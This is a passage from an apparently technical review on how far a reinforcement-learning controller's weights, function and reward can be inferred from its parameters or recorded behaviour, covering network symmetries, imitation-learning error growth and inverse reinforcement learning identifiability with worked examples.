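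The construction needs at least two hidden layers, four units in the last hidden layer and two outputs. It would apply to a ReLU network with LeLaR's three hidden layers and three wheel-torque outputs, but not to the cart controller, which has one output.

In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) construct networks that are not identifiable as a whole even though each pair of consecutive layers is, so checking a network layer by layer may not be enough to establish identifiability. For generic networks with two hidden layers, they show that the function determines a first-layer crease if some second-layer unit is on somewhere along it. Where no second-layer unit is on, the crease can disappear from the function. They also give an efficient algorithm for deciding whether two sets of weights compute the same function, but only for a restricted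 class called bottleneck networks.

### Partial or approximate knowledge of the function

Knowing the function on part of the input space can be enough to determine a network's weights up to symmetries such as reordering neurons. Tanh networks are analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so two that agree exactly on any small open region agree everywhere. ReLU networks lack this property because a crease outside the region doesn't affect the function inside it. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give conditions under which agreement on a subset of inputs still determines a ReLU network's weights up to reordering and rescaling.

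Approximate knowledge is much weaker. Consider a pair of ReLU units that contributes

1,000 × [ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.000001)]

to the output. This never exceeds 0.001, so someone who measures the cart's push to the nearest hundredth could not tell it from zero. The outgoing weights could be 1,000 and −1,000, or both could be zero. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a general result of this kind for networks with at least three units in the first hidden layer. The functions of such networks can approach zero everywhere while any weights that produce them grow without limit. An exact theorem about identifiability therefore does not guarantee that a small error in the measured actions leads to a small error in the weights.

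### Are networks from different seeds reordered copies?

For many controllers, different seeds clearly don't produce reordered copies of the same network, because reordered copies would have exactly the same function. The functions of Hussing and colleagues' SAC networks differed between seeds, and the robot policies in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) behaved substantially differently from seed to seed. In a peg-insertion task, some of these policies learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and gripping it again.

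The pendulum's left and right swing-ups show the difference between a symmetry of the network and a symmetry of the task. If we reverse the signs of a left-starting controller's first-layer weights on sin β and angular velocity, its output weights and its output bias, we get the mirror-image controller, which starts to the right. The two controllers earn the same return but compute different functions, so no reordering or sign flip that preserves the function can turn one into the other.

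Researchers have mostly studied the weaker question of whether reordering can bring two networks into the same basin of the training objective. The usual test is to average their weights. Without reordering, averaging can fail even for two copies of the same network, as it did for the two-unit network whose swapped copies averaged to all zeros. The loss barrier, which measures this failure, is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between two networks exceeds the corresponding average of their own losses.

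Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that this barrier largely disappears once the units are in matching order. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa developed three algorithms for finding such an order. They removed the barrier between independently trained ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, and argued that the loss often has nearly a single basin after reordering, though they also gave a counterexample.

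According to *BUMP* (2026), the original demonstration of this result worked only with a particular kind of normalisation and with networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Jordan and colleagues then extended it to other kinds of normalisation and to networks without normalisation. In 2025, Theus and colleagues extended it to transformers by allowing symmetries beyond reordering.

Matching often shrinks the barrier without removing it. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports a case in which matching reduced the accuracy barrier from 14.2 to 1.5 percentage points for image classifiers that divide their work among four subnetworks. For narrow networks, the basins can be truly separate. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) constructs cases in which different optimisers provably end in different regions of zero loss, with a barrier between them.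 *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes independently trained networks as distant and unaligned, and notes that a straight path between networks typically requires either reordering or a shared early phase of training.

These matching results come from supervised learning. Two networks in the same basin can still act differently, as the one-weight linear controller does at gains of 0.5 and 0.618. So someone who trained a new network and reordered its units to match the unknown one as well as possible would still not have the unknown weights.

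### When the ambiguity matters

Symmetries don't matter for predicting actions, because every copy of the cart controller gives the same push in every state. An accident investigator or auditor could use any of them. An outsider who wants a single set of weights can adopt a convention, such as making every tanh unit's bias positive and listing the units in order of bias.

Because of this ambiguity, a claim about an individual weight or unit, such as "the seventh unit has the largest weight", can be true of one network and false of another with the same function. Even the truth of "this unit switches on when the pole leans left" can differ between such networks, since Ramakrishnan's two networks have the same function but opposite activity in every unit. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues argue more generally that interpreting a network's internal features is more meaningful if its function determines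 its weights up to the elementary symmetries.

This problem directly affects methods that use weights as input data. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) tries to use the weights of PPO agents to predict how well the agents generalise. One version arranges the weights of all layers in a single array and feeds it to a network of the type used for images. Reordering an agent's hidden units would change this array, even though the agent would behave the same. Another version uses statistics for each layer. Reordering doesn't change ordinary averages, but a sign flip or rescaling still can.

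*NNiT* (2026) measured how much the order of units can matter. It trained a model on the weights of thousands of robot control policies to generate new ones. On a task that involves picking up a cube, the generated policies succeeded 78.8% of the time. When the researchers randomly reordered the units of every policy in the training data, without changing any policy's actions, none of the 80 generated policies worked. The experiment shows that a method can depend heavily on a feature of the weights that has no effect on behaviour, though it did not test whether policies from different seeds match.

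Rescaled copies can also start to behave differently if someone trains them further. Take a ReLU unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, and a copy in which they are 10 and 0.1. The two produce the same outputs, but a small step of plain gradient ascent with the same step size changes the product of the weights about 50 times as much in the copy. Reordered and sign-flipped copies continue to behave identically if they train on the same data and their optimiser's stored averages are reordered or sign-flipped to match. An outsider therefore needs the actual scale of a ReLU controller's weights to predict how further training will change it, and the controller's actions do not reveal that scale.

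Someone who has stolen a controller could disguise it by reordering and rescaling its units. Its weights would then look little like the original's if compared one by one. An investigator would do better to compare the two controllers' actions or their full collections of path products, both of which would still match.

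## What recorded behaviour reveals about the controller's function

Someone who knew the controller's action in every state would know its function, even without its weights. But a record of the controller's behaviour contains actions only for the states the system visited, and a good controller keeps the system in a small set of states.

In the one-number system with the controller u = −0.618x, a recording can quickly stop providing new information. Each step multiplies x by 0.382. If the run starts at x = 1 and an observer records actions to two decimal places, the first six actions are nonzero and all later ones are zero. Recording a thousand more steps would add nothing about how the controller responds to large values of x.

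The pendulum controller spends most of its 200 steps balancing the rod near the upright position. On a 100 by 100 grid of angles and velocities, one run could visit at most 200 of the 10,000 cells, and it visits far fewer because the balancing steps keep returning to the same cells. Runs from other starting positions add new cells as the rod swings up, but they all end near the upright position too.

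### Persistent excitation

Engineers who build models of systems from recorded data, a field called system identification, have a standard condition for a record to be informative enough. In its basic form, it requires the recorded states to vary in every direction, and to keep doing so. A sequence of states x_t is persistently exciting if there are a window length N and a constant c > 0 such that

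Σ (v · x_t)² ≥ c, summed over any N consecutive steps

for every direction v of length 1. If the states never move in some direction v, the sum for that direction is zero and the condition fails. It also fails if the states vary in every direction at first but then settle to zero, as they do under a good controller without disturbances.

Mao and He (2023), in *Unidentifiability of System Dynamics*, note that many identification methods simply assume persistent excitation. A small example shows what can happen without it. The state has two components, and the action u affects only the second:

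x₁′ = x₁ + 0.5x₂

x₂′ = −0.5x₁ + x₂ + u

Two controllers compute a command u from the state (x₁, x₂). Controller A uses u = −(x₁ + 2x₂) and controller B uses u = −x₂. Both bring the state to zero from any start. From (1, −1), both command 1, and the state moves to (0.5, −0.5). Both then command 0.5, and the state keeps halving, so the two records from this start are identical forever. The controllers still compute different functions, since at (1, 1) controller A commands −3 and controller B commands −1.

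The reason is that x₁ + x₂ stays at zero throughout the run. Any linear controller that fits the record has the form

u = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + β(x₁ + x₂)

with β = −1.5 for A and β = −0.5 for B. The record fixes the coefficient 0.5 but contains no information about β, however long it is. Mao and He give a general test for this situation, based on how much each parameter affects the data. Here, a small change in the gain on x₁ would change the recorded actions in proportion to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and a change in the gain on x₂ would change them in proportion to −1, −0.5, −0.25. One series is a multiple of the other, so neither gain is identifiable on its own.

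Knowing the dynamics helps a little. Under any of these controllers, x₁ + x₂ is multiplied by 1 + β at every step, so the controller stabilises the system only if β lies between −2 and 0. An outsider who knows that the controller stabilises the system can conclude that its command at (1, 1) is between −4 and 0. One exact sample away from the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 would determine β.

Disturbances can supply such samples, but a good controller suppresses them. Suppose they give x₁ + x₂ a standard deviation of δ, and each recorded action has an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ. A least-squares fit to N samples then estimates β with a standard error of about

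σ / (δ√N)

With σ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, estimating β with an error of 0.1 takes about 100 samples. If the controller keeps δ at 0.001, the same precision takes about 10,000.

An observer who doesn't know the dynamics also can't always work out how the system would move under a different controller. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, consider a system x′ = ax + bu plus random noise. Under a fixed controller u = Kx, the observer can read K from the actions, but the system's movement reveals only the combined coefficient a + bK, not a and b separately. With K = −0.618, for example, a system with a = 1 and b = 1 moves exactly like one with a = 1.618 and b = 2.

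Varying the actions would separate a from b, but it would also worsen control. Vignola and colleagues explain that a learner that always uses the best controller for its current model may keep collecting data that cannot reveal the model's errors. In the worst case, the total performance lost while learning to control an unknown linear system over T steps grows like √T. The owner of a finished controller has no reason to run such experiments.

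Some designers may even want an uninformative record. Mao and He study how to hide a system's dynamics from a passive observer who sees its inputs and outputs. For a broad class of linear systems, they prove that hiding the dynamics is equivalent to using a low-rank controller, one whose actions respond to fewer independent combinations of the state than they could. They also give a method for designing one at low cost.

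### Why neural networks leave more room

For a linear controller, a few well-chosen samples determine the action everywhere. A neural network can respond one way inside the recorded region and another way outside it. Suppose a record covers states x between −1 and 1, and the controller has one hidden layer of tanh units. Adding one more unit and adjusting the output bias can add this term to the action:

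½[1 + tanh(10(x − 3))]

At x = 1 the term is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, far below the precision of any recording. Above x = 4 it is almost exactly 1. The two networks would therefore produce the same record, but their actions would differ by a full unit outside the recorded range.

This is consistent with the theorem that tanh networks agreeing exactly on a small open region agree everywhere, because the two networks do differ inside the region, though by too little to measure. A record also consists of separate points along a few paths, which do not fill an open region.

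Networks tend to learn smooth functions, which justifies some confidence about the controller's actions close to the recorded states, but not far from them. For example, if the action changes by at most 2 for each unit of distance in the state, then the action 0.1 away from an exact sample is known to within 0.2. Five units away, the margin is 10, which rules out nothing for a motor limited to torques between −2 and 2.

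### One hundred copies of a taxi driver

Different models can make the same predictions but differ internally. This is called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) looked for the effect in controllers for a simulated taxi.

The taxi has to pick up passengers and deliver them before it runs out of fuel. Its six actions are moving in each of four directions, picking up and dropping off. Its state has ten components, including its position, the passenger's location and destination, the fuel level and the number of completed jobs. The first job is fixed, and each later passenger appears at random at one of four locations.

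Gross and colleagues first computed an optimal controller for completing five jobs. They recorded its action in every state of the model, which is much more than a passive observer would see. They then trained 100 neural networks on this dataset by behavioural cloning, changing only the random seed. The networks therefore all learned by imitating the same controller, not by reinforcement learning.

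The researchers used a tool called COOL-MC to compare the networks, because passengers appear at random and a few test runs could not have proved that two networks behave identically. For each network, the tool starts from the taxi's initial state, computes the network's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this until no new relevant states appear. The result is a complete map of what can happen under that network, with exact probabilities.

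The 100 networks produced ten different maps. Eighty-two networks shared a single map and completed five jobs with probability 1. The other 18 sometimes or always failed, even though their training data included the right action for every state.

The 82 matching networks still differed internally. For each network, the researchers ranked the ten inputs by how sensitive the output was to them. The paper lists 21 networks that share their ranking with at least one other, and these alone have nine different rankings. The "done" flag is first in all nine, although it marks the end of a run and presumably never changes while the taxi is driving. The fuel level is second in some rankings, and one of the taxi's coordinates is second in others.

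The researchers then took five of the matching networks and raised the number of jobs. The table gives each network's probability of completing them all:

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
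| Optimal controller | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a six-job run, the taxi has to drive after completing five jobs, which never happens in a five-job run. Someone with a record of every possible five-job run could not have predicted which of these networks would fail with six jobs.

A majority vote among the five networks completed seven of the ten jobs. Choosing the right network's action in each state would have completed all ten, but identifying that action required a model of the task and its goal.

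The experiment proves that controllers with different functions can behave identically in normal operation, but it does not show how often this happens among controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Those controllers may differ more, because each one generates its own training data. Hussing and colleagues' SAC networks, for instance, chose different actions even in states they visited.

### How small copying errors grow

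The copies discussed so far matched the original exactly on the record, but in practice a copy makes small errors there too. These errors matter little to someone who only wants to predict the original's next action in a familiar state. But if an investigator uses the copy to simulate a whole run, or an engineer lets it control the real system, each error may lead to a less familiar state, where the next error is larger.

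Theorists study this effect in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert, which here is the original controller. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the classic bound. Suppose a run lasts H steps, the reward per step is between 0 and 1, and the copy chooses a different action from the original in a fraction ε of the states that the original visits. Then, up to a constant factor,

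J(original) − J(copy) ≤ H²ε

where J is the expected total reward, without discounting. The chance of at least one mistake during the run is at most Hε. After a mistake, the copy may be in a state unlike any in the record and lose all the remaining reward, which is at most H. Multiplying the two gives H²ε. For a run of 200 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the bound is a loss of 4 out of 200. At one in 1,000 it is 40.

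*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reports that Ross and Bagnell also showed that the quadratic growth can occur in a problem with only three states. But the bound starts from the average error per step, and Foster and colleagues get a better result by considering whole runs.

They train the copy by maximising the probability it assigns to the recorded actions, which is already common practice. Let n be the number of recorded runs, R the largest possible total reward, and |Π| the number of controllers that the copyist considers possible. If the original is deterministic and is one of these controllers, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

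J(original) − J(copy) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The length of the run appears only through R. The key step is that the chance of the copy departing from the original at some point in a run is the same whichever of them is in control, because both visit the same states until they first disagree. The copyist can therefore estimate this chance from the original's runs without knowing where the copy would go afterwards.

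The bound also requires the set of possible controllers to stay the same size as runs get longer. This is reasonable for a network that uses the same weights at every step. If the controller could follow a separate rule at each step, log|Π| would grow with H, and the quadratic growth would return.

For a neural network, the guarantee can be very weak. A network with 4,481 weights of 32 bits each has 2^143,392 possible settings, a number whose natural logarithm is about 99,000. The bound therefore rules out losing the entire reward only after about 800,000 recorded runs. Copying a controller in practice takes far less data, because most of those settings are nothing like a working controller or duplicate one another.

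Foster and colleagues tested the theory by copying controllers they had trained with reinforcement learning. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's relative loss did not grow with the length of the run.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The results above measure exact agreement, which makes sense for a taxi with six actions, but a copy of a controller with continuous actions is nearly always slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) illustrate this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* with functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most 1. From n exact samples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the function, but in the worst case the chance of matching it exactly at a new random point is zero.

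A simple calculation shows how such errors can grow. Suppose a difference between two states, or between two actions, can carry over in full to the next state, and the copy's action changes by as much as the state does. A state error of e can then contribute e directly and another e through the action. If the copy also makes a fresh error ε at each step,

e_(t+1) ≤ 2e_t + ε

and the state error after t steps is at most (2^t − 1)ε. After 20 steps, this is about a million times ε. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, prove that losses proportional to 2^H can actually occur under assumptions of this kind.

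The same danger arises in the system with two components. The controller u = x₁ has β = 0.5 and fits the record from (1, −1) perfectly, but it multiplies any error in x₁ + x₂ by 1.5 at every step, so an error of 0.001 passes 1 after 18 steps. Fitting a linear controller to the record by gradient descent, starting from zero gains, gives β = 0. That copy leaves the error unchanged, while controllers A and B both halve its size at every step.

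The problem can persist even if the system is stable, meaning that the effects of any disturbance die out. Simchowitz and colleagues define a strong form of stability, in which the effect of a disturbance after t steps is at most Cρ^t times its original size, for constants C and ρ with ρ below 1. They require this both when the system runs under the original controller and when it runs without feedback.

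Their proof uses two systems with two-component actions. With one choice of its parameter, they are:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁′ | 1.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + u₁ | −0.95x₁ + 0.3x₂ + u₁ |
| x₂′ | −0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₂ | 0.6x₂ + u₂ |
| Original's u₁ | −1.2x₁ − 0.3x₂ | 0.95x₁ − 0.3x₂ |
| Original's u₂ | 0.3x₁ | 0 |

Both systems settle without control input. Under its own controller, each system sets x₁ to zero and multiplies x₂ by 0.6 at each step. If every recorded run starts with x₁ = 0, the two records are identical and contain no information about how either controller responds to x₁.

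A linear copy that matches the record must still have some gain a from x₁ to u₁. In system 1, the copy multiplies x₁ by 1.2 + a at every step, so a must be between −2.2 and −0.2 for stability. In system 2, the factor is −0.95 + a, so a must be between −0.05 and 1.95. No value satisfies both conditions. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes errors in x₁ grow by 7.5% per step in either system.

An exact linear copy would never leave x₁ = 0, so the full construction adds a region where the original follows a complicated nonlinear rule. Some runs start there, and the copy's unavoidable error in that region pushes x₁ away from zero. The general theorem says that some copy can achieve an average error of order ε_n on the original's states. But for any copying method that returns a simple controller, there is a system in the family where the extra cost is at least a constant times

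min{1.05^H ε_n, 1/(ML²)}

ε_n shrinks as the number of recorded runs n grows. "Simple" means that the action depends only on the current state, apart from noise whose distribution is the same everywhere. It also means that the average action is a smooth function of the state. L limits the slope of this function and M limits its curvature. If H, the number of steps in a run, is 100, then 1.05^H is about 131, and if H is 200, it is about 17,000.

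The result covers any way of using the record, including methods that know the reward. More complicated copies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can escape it. If the system is unstable without feedback, however, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to

min{2^H ε_n, 1}

for every copying method that has only the recorded runs. This proof needs a state with enough components, about 30 for a run of 20 steps.

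These are worst cases, and the walking robot that Foster and colleagues used also has continuous actions. The lower bounds also assume that the copyist doesn't know the dynamics. Someone who knows them could consider only copies that stabilise the system. If the copy and the system together have stability constants C and ρ, and the copy's action changes by at most L per unit change in the state, then the extra cost is at most

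C(2 + L) / (1 − ρ)

times the copy's total action error on the original's states. With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, this factor is 30, however long the run. But a stable copy may still be wrong in unvisited states, just as controllers A and B both stabilise their system and disagree at (1, 1).

A low error on held-out data does not rule out exponential growth. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained copies on their difficult system, the error on held-out recordings fell during training, but the copies got worse at controlling the system.

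### When the record covers enough

Better coverage can keep the copy's extra cost from growing exponentially with H. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this cost grows at most in proportion to H if the original stabilises the system, both controllers are smooth, the copy's error on the record is small enough, and the recorded states are "well-spread". States are well-spread if, at every step after the first, they have a smooth probability density over a region with some width in every direction and rarely fall near its edge.

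Adding random noise to the actions is one way to get such coverage. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse records in which some runs have noise added to the original's actions. This keeps the copy's error from growing exponentially, even if the system is unstable without feedback, as long as the original stabilises it.

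The noise does not have to be persistently exciting. A copy's errors enter the system through its actions, so noise on the original's actions pushes the state in the same directions as those errors would. In the example with controllers A and B, adding 0.1 to u makes x₁ + x₂ equal to 0.1 at the next step, where the two controllers' commands differ by 0.1.

A passive observer cannot add this noise and has to rely on wind, friction and other natural disturbances. Choosing the controller's inputs directly would reveal even more, but only an observer who can query the controller can do that.

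### Rounded, clipped and random actions

Even in visited states, the record may not contain the network's exact output. The pendulum's motor cannot exceed 2 newton metres, so outputs of 2.5 and 25 both appear as a torque of 2. The observer learns only that the output was at least 2. This loses a lot of information during a swing-up that uses full torque most of the time.

A controller with a few discrete actions usually computes a score for each and takes the action with the highest score. If one network scores two actions 1.0 and 0.9 and another scores them 5 and −3, both choose the first action and the record is the same. The record contains the chosen action but not the scores, so it does not show how close the controller was to acting differently.

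Rounding is a milder version of the problem. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, study copies that learn from rounded actions. If the original acts at random to some extent, the system is stable and the controllers respond smoothly to the state, the copy's loss is at most of order

H√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + H²ε_q

where ε_q is the typical rounding error. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. They also prove that, for deterministic originals, no method in a broad class can guarantee a loss below a constant times H(1/n + ε_q).

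Different controllers can produce identical records. If actions are rounded to one decimal place, a controller that always commands 0.12 and one that always commands 0.14 are both recorded as 0.1. When the action varies with the state, the record can be more informative than the rounding suggests. For the controller −0.618x, the recorded action switches from 0 to −0.1 at x = 0.081, so someone who locates that switch precisely can recover the gain.

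If the owner leaves exploration noise on, each recorded action is the network's intended action plus a random amount. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging 100 actions from nearly the same state reduces the error to about 0.01, but few states outside the normal operating range will recur that often. Foster and colleagues show that a copy's loss after n recorded runs generally falls only as 1/√n when the original is stochastic, compared with 1/n when it is deterministic. Halving the loss therefore takes four times as many runs for a stochastic original, instead of twice as many.

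Randomness can also help the observer. It moves the system into new states, and for discrete actions it can reveal the differences between their scores. If a softmax controller chooses one of two actions 73% of the time in some state, that action's score must be about 1 higher than the other's. A controller that always takes the higher-scoring action would never reveal the size of this difference.

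### Missing inputs and internal memory

The record may also omit an input the controller uses. Suppose a controller computes u = −x + z, where z is a sensor reading missing from the record. If z equals 0.5x during normal operation, the record fits u = −0.5x perfectly. But if a fault later sets z to zero, the controller commands −x, twice what the fitted rule predicts.

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, call the resulting loss misspecification error. They describe legged robots whose original controller uses information that exists only in simulation, and self-driving cars that cannot recognise a hand gesture that a human driver responds to. A copy that lacks such information cannot match the original everywhere, even with more data or computation.

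Errors in the recorded states can bias even a simple fit. If an observer measures x from outside with a random error as large as the variation in x, least squares gives half the true gain, so a gain of 0.618 is estimated as 0.309. More samples make the estimate more precise but do not remove the bias. A good controller increases the bias because it keeps the variation in x small.

A controller's memory is an input that a record of states and actions leaves out. Some networks carry information from one step to the next, so their action depends on the past as well as the current state. Suppose a controller reaches a position, waits exactly five steps and then moves. The record shows five waits and one move for that position. A copy without memory would learn to move with probability 1/6 at each step. It would wait five steps on average, but it would move immediately 17% of the time and wait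 ten steps or more 16% of the time.

Lazzati and colleagues found behaviour that depends on past observations in recordings of people operating simulated robot arms. When opening a drawer, the operators paused at the handle before pulling, and a copy of their behaviour based on the current image made its largest errors there. Across 90 tasks, the image from ten steps earlier predicted an action better than the current image did. The operators' reaction times may explain part of this delay, but a network with memory can create the same difficulty.

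Each step of history added to the copy's input multiplies the number of possible inputs, so the record covers a smaller share of them. Lazzati and colleagues note that copies with access to the full history typically perform very poorly in practice. Recording more often does not make up for a log that omits the contents of the controller's memory. Even when the copy needs only a short history, part of it can be missing because of gaps in the log, as in LeLaR's public telemetry.

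## Inferring the reward from behaviour, and behaviour from the reward

An observer who has a record of a controller's behaviour but doesn't know its reward could try to infer the reward from the record, then compute the best action for that reward in states the record doesn't cover. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Control engineers, who usually work with cost functions, call it inverse optimal control.

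Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost by observing an optimal controller. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell took up the problem for machine learning in 2000. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they argued that a reward is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a policy. For example, the pendulum's three-term reward is much shorter than its network's list of weights.

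### Different rewards, same behaviour

If the reward is the same for every state and action, every controller is optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell avoided such rewards by choosing one under which the observed controller beats every alternative by a margin, but this is a convention for picking one candidate.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the best controllers unchanged. Adding a constant does too, as long as runs never end early. But in CartPole, a run ends early if the pole falls. Subtracting 2 from CartPole's reward of 1 per step would make it −1, so the best controller would drop the pole as fast as possible.

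A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and define a new reward for moving from s to s′ with action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the discounted return over an endless run, the γΦ(s′) added at one step cancels the Φ(s) subtracted at the next. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every controller's return from s₀ changes by this amount, so their ranking stays the same.

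For example, suppose there are three states, A, B and C. The controller can move from A to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. The discount factor is 0.5, and the potential is 4 in C and zero elsewhere.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 |
| A to C | 0 | 2 |
| C to B | 4 | 0 |

Under either reward, always going straight to B earns a return of 1.33 from A, and always going through C earns 2.29. The best controller goes through C in both cases, so an observer cannot tell from any record of its moves whether the reward comes from entering C or leaving it.

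The two rewards have different optimal routes if the discount factor falls to 0.1. Going straight to B then earns 1.01 under both. Going through C earns only 0.40 under the original reward, because the 4 points come one step later, but 2.00 under the shaped one. An observer who inferred the shaped reward would wrongly predict that a controller retrained with the new discount factor still goes through C.

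### What a noisy controller reveals

A controller that sometimes takes inferior actions reveals more than a perfect one, provided that its mistakes follow a known rule. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the controller maximises its reward plus an entropy bonus with a known weight λ, which is SAC's temperature under another name. Its probability of choosing action a in state s is then

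π(a | s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ]

where V(s) is the best achievable value from s, bonus included, and Q(s, a) is the immediate reward f(s, a) plus the discounted value of the next state. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

The observer can estimate the policy π from a long record, but doesn't know the value function V. Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of V gives a reward for which π is exactly optimal. The observer can tell from the action probabilities how much better one action is than another overall, but not how much of that advantage comes immediately and how much comes later.

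With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, so one number per state remains undetermined. Rescaling the reward now changes the policy because of the entropy bonus, but an observer who doesn't know λ can recover only the ratio f/λ, so the scale is still ambiguous.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with ten states and five actions, giving the algorithm the exact policy and dynamics. From six random starting points, it found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but none matched the true reward.

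These results assume that the observer knows the policy in every state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers continuous states and actions, and shows that the reward can additionally take any value on state-action pairs that the controller never reaches.

### What makes the reward unique

An observer can separate immediate from later rewards by using a second controller trained on the same reward with a different discount factor or different dynamics. With n states and k actions, each controller gives nk equations, one for each state and action, and the true reward f must satisfy both sets. Subtracting one set from the other eliminates f and leaves nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values of the two V functions. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two problems differ enough, these equations either have no solution or determine the reward up to a constant.

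In Cao and colleagues' test problem, that means 50 equations in 20 unknowns. They recovered the true reward up to a constant, with some numerical error, using one policy trained with a discount factor of 0.95 and another trained with 0.25. In practice, the policies would be estimates, and they warn that small errors in these estimates can cause large errors in the reward if the equations are nearly redundant.

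*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three controllers and notes that observing policies can never remove the last degree of freedom. An observer who can choose the environments may not need many. An algorithm in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) needs a number of environments that grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

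Side information can replace the second controller. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2026 result by van der Laan and colleagues that applies when the observer knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. If switching the motor off always earned zero reward, for example, the observer would have one equation per state, as many as there are free numbers.

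An outsider studying a deployed network rarely has any of this, because the owner typically deploys one network, trained with one discount factor for one machine.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

The observer may not need the exact reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general criterion: an ambiguity is harmless for some use if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in that use. The table applies it to four changes, for runs that never end early:

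| Change to the reward | Best policy, same task | Noisy policy at a known temperature | Best policy, new dynamics | Best policy, new discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Positive rescaling | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| Potential-based shaping | Same | Same | Same | May differ |
| Moving reward between possible next states | Same | Same | May differ | Same |

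The last row applies when an action's outcome is random and the reward depends on that outcome. Suppose an action leads to two states with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of −10 and 12, so both produce the same behaviour. If the first state's probability rises to 90%, the averages become 1 and −7.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the dynamics change, for any choice of expected values under the new dynamics, some reward produces those values and still fits the old behaviour perfectly.

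Shaping remains harmless under new dynamics only if the reward also depends on the next state. Cao and colleagues' f(s, a) contains an average over next states, which new dynamics would change, so a second environment can help to identify the reward.

Records of an optimal controller narrow down the reward even less. Skalse and colleagues find that in states the controller could reach but never visits, the reward can take almost any value that doesn't make going there worthwhile. Two rewards can also have the same optimal policies but rank the others differently. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest preserving the whole ranking when the training algorithm may not find an optimal policy, as is usual in deep reinforcement learning.

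### Linear-quadratic controllers

Inverse problems are easiest to analyse for linear systems with quadratic costs. In the one-dimensional system x′ = x + u, an observer who knows that the cost contains only x² and u² terms can infer from the gain 0.618 that they have equal weights. If the cost may also contain an xu term, the observer cannot rule out x² + 2xu + 2u², which gives the same gain. This cost is x² + u² shaped with the potential x².

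*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies a controller that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, applies only the first action, and then plans again. The observer knows the dynamics and the planning horizon, and sees the states and the applied actions. The first action is always u = Mx + b, where x is the state, and the matrix M and the vector b depend on the cost.

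With n state components and m action components, M and b together contain m(n + 1) numbers, so an observer can recover at most that many cost parameters, however long the record. With one state component and one action component, the limit is two. A new observation adds no information if its state lies in the affine hull of the earlier states, the smallest line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface that contains them all.

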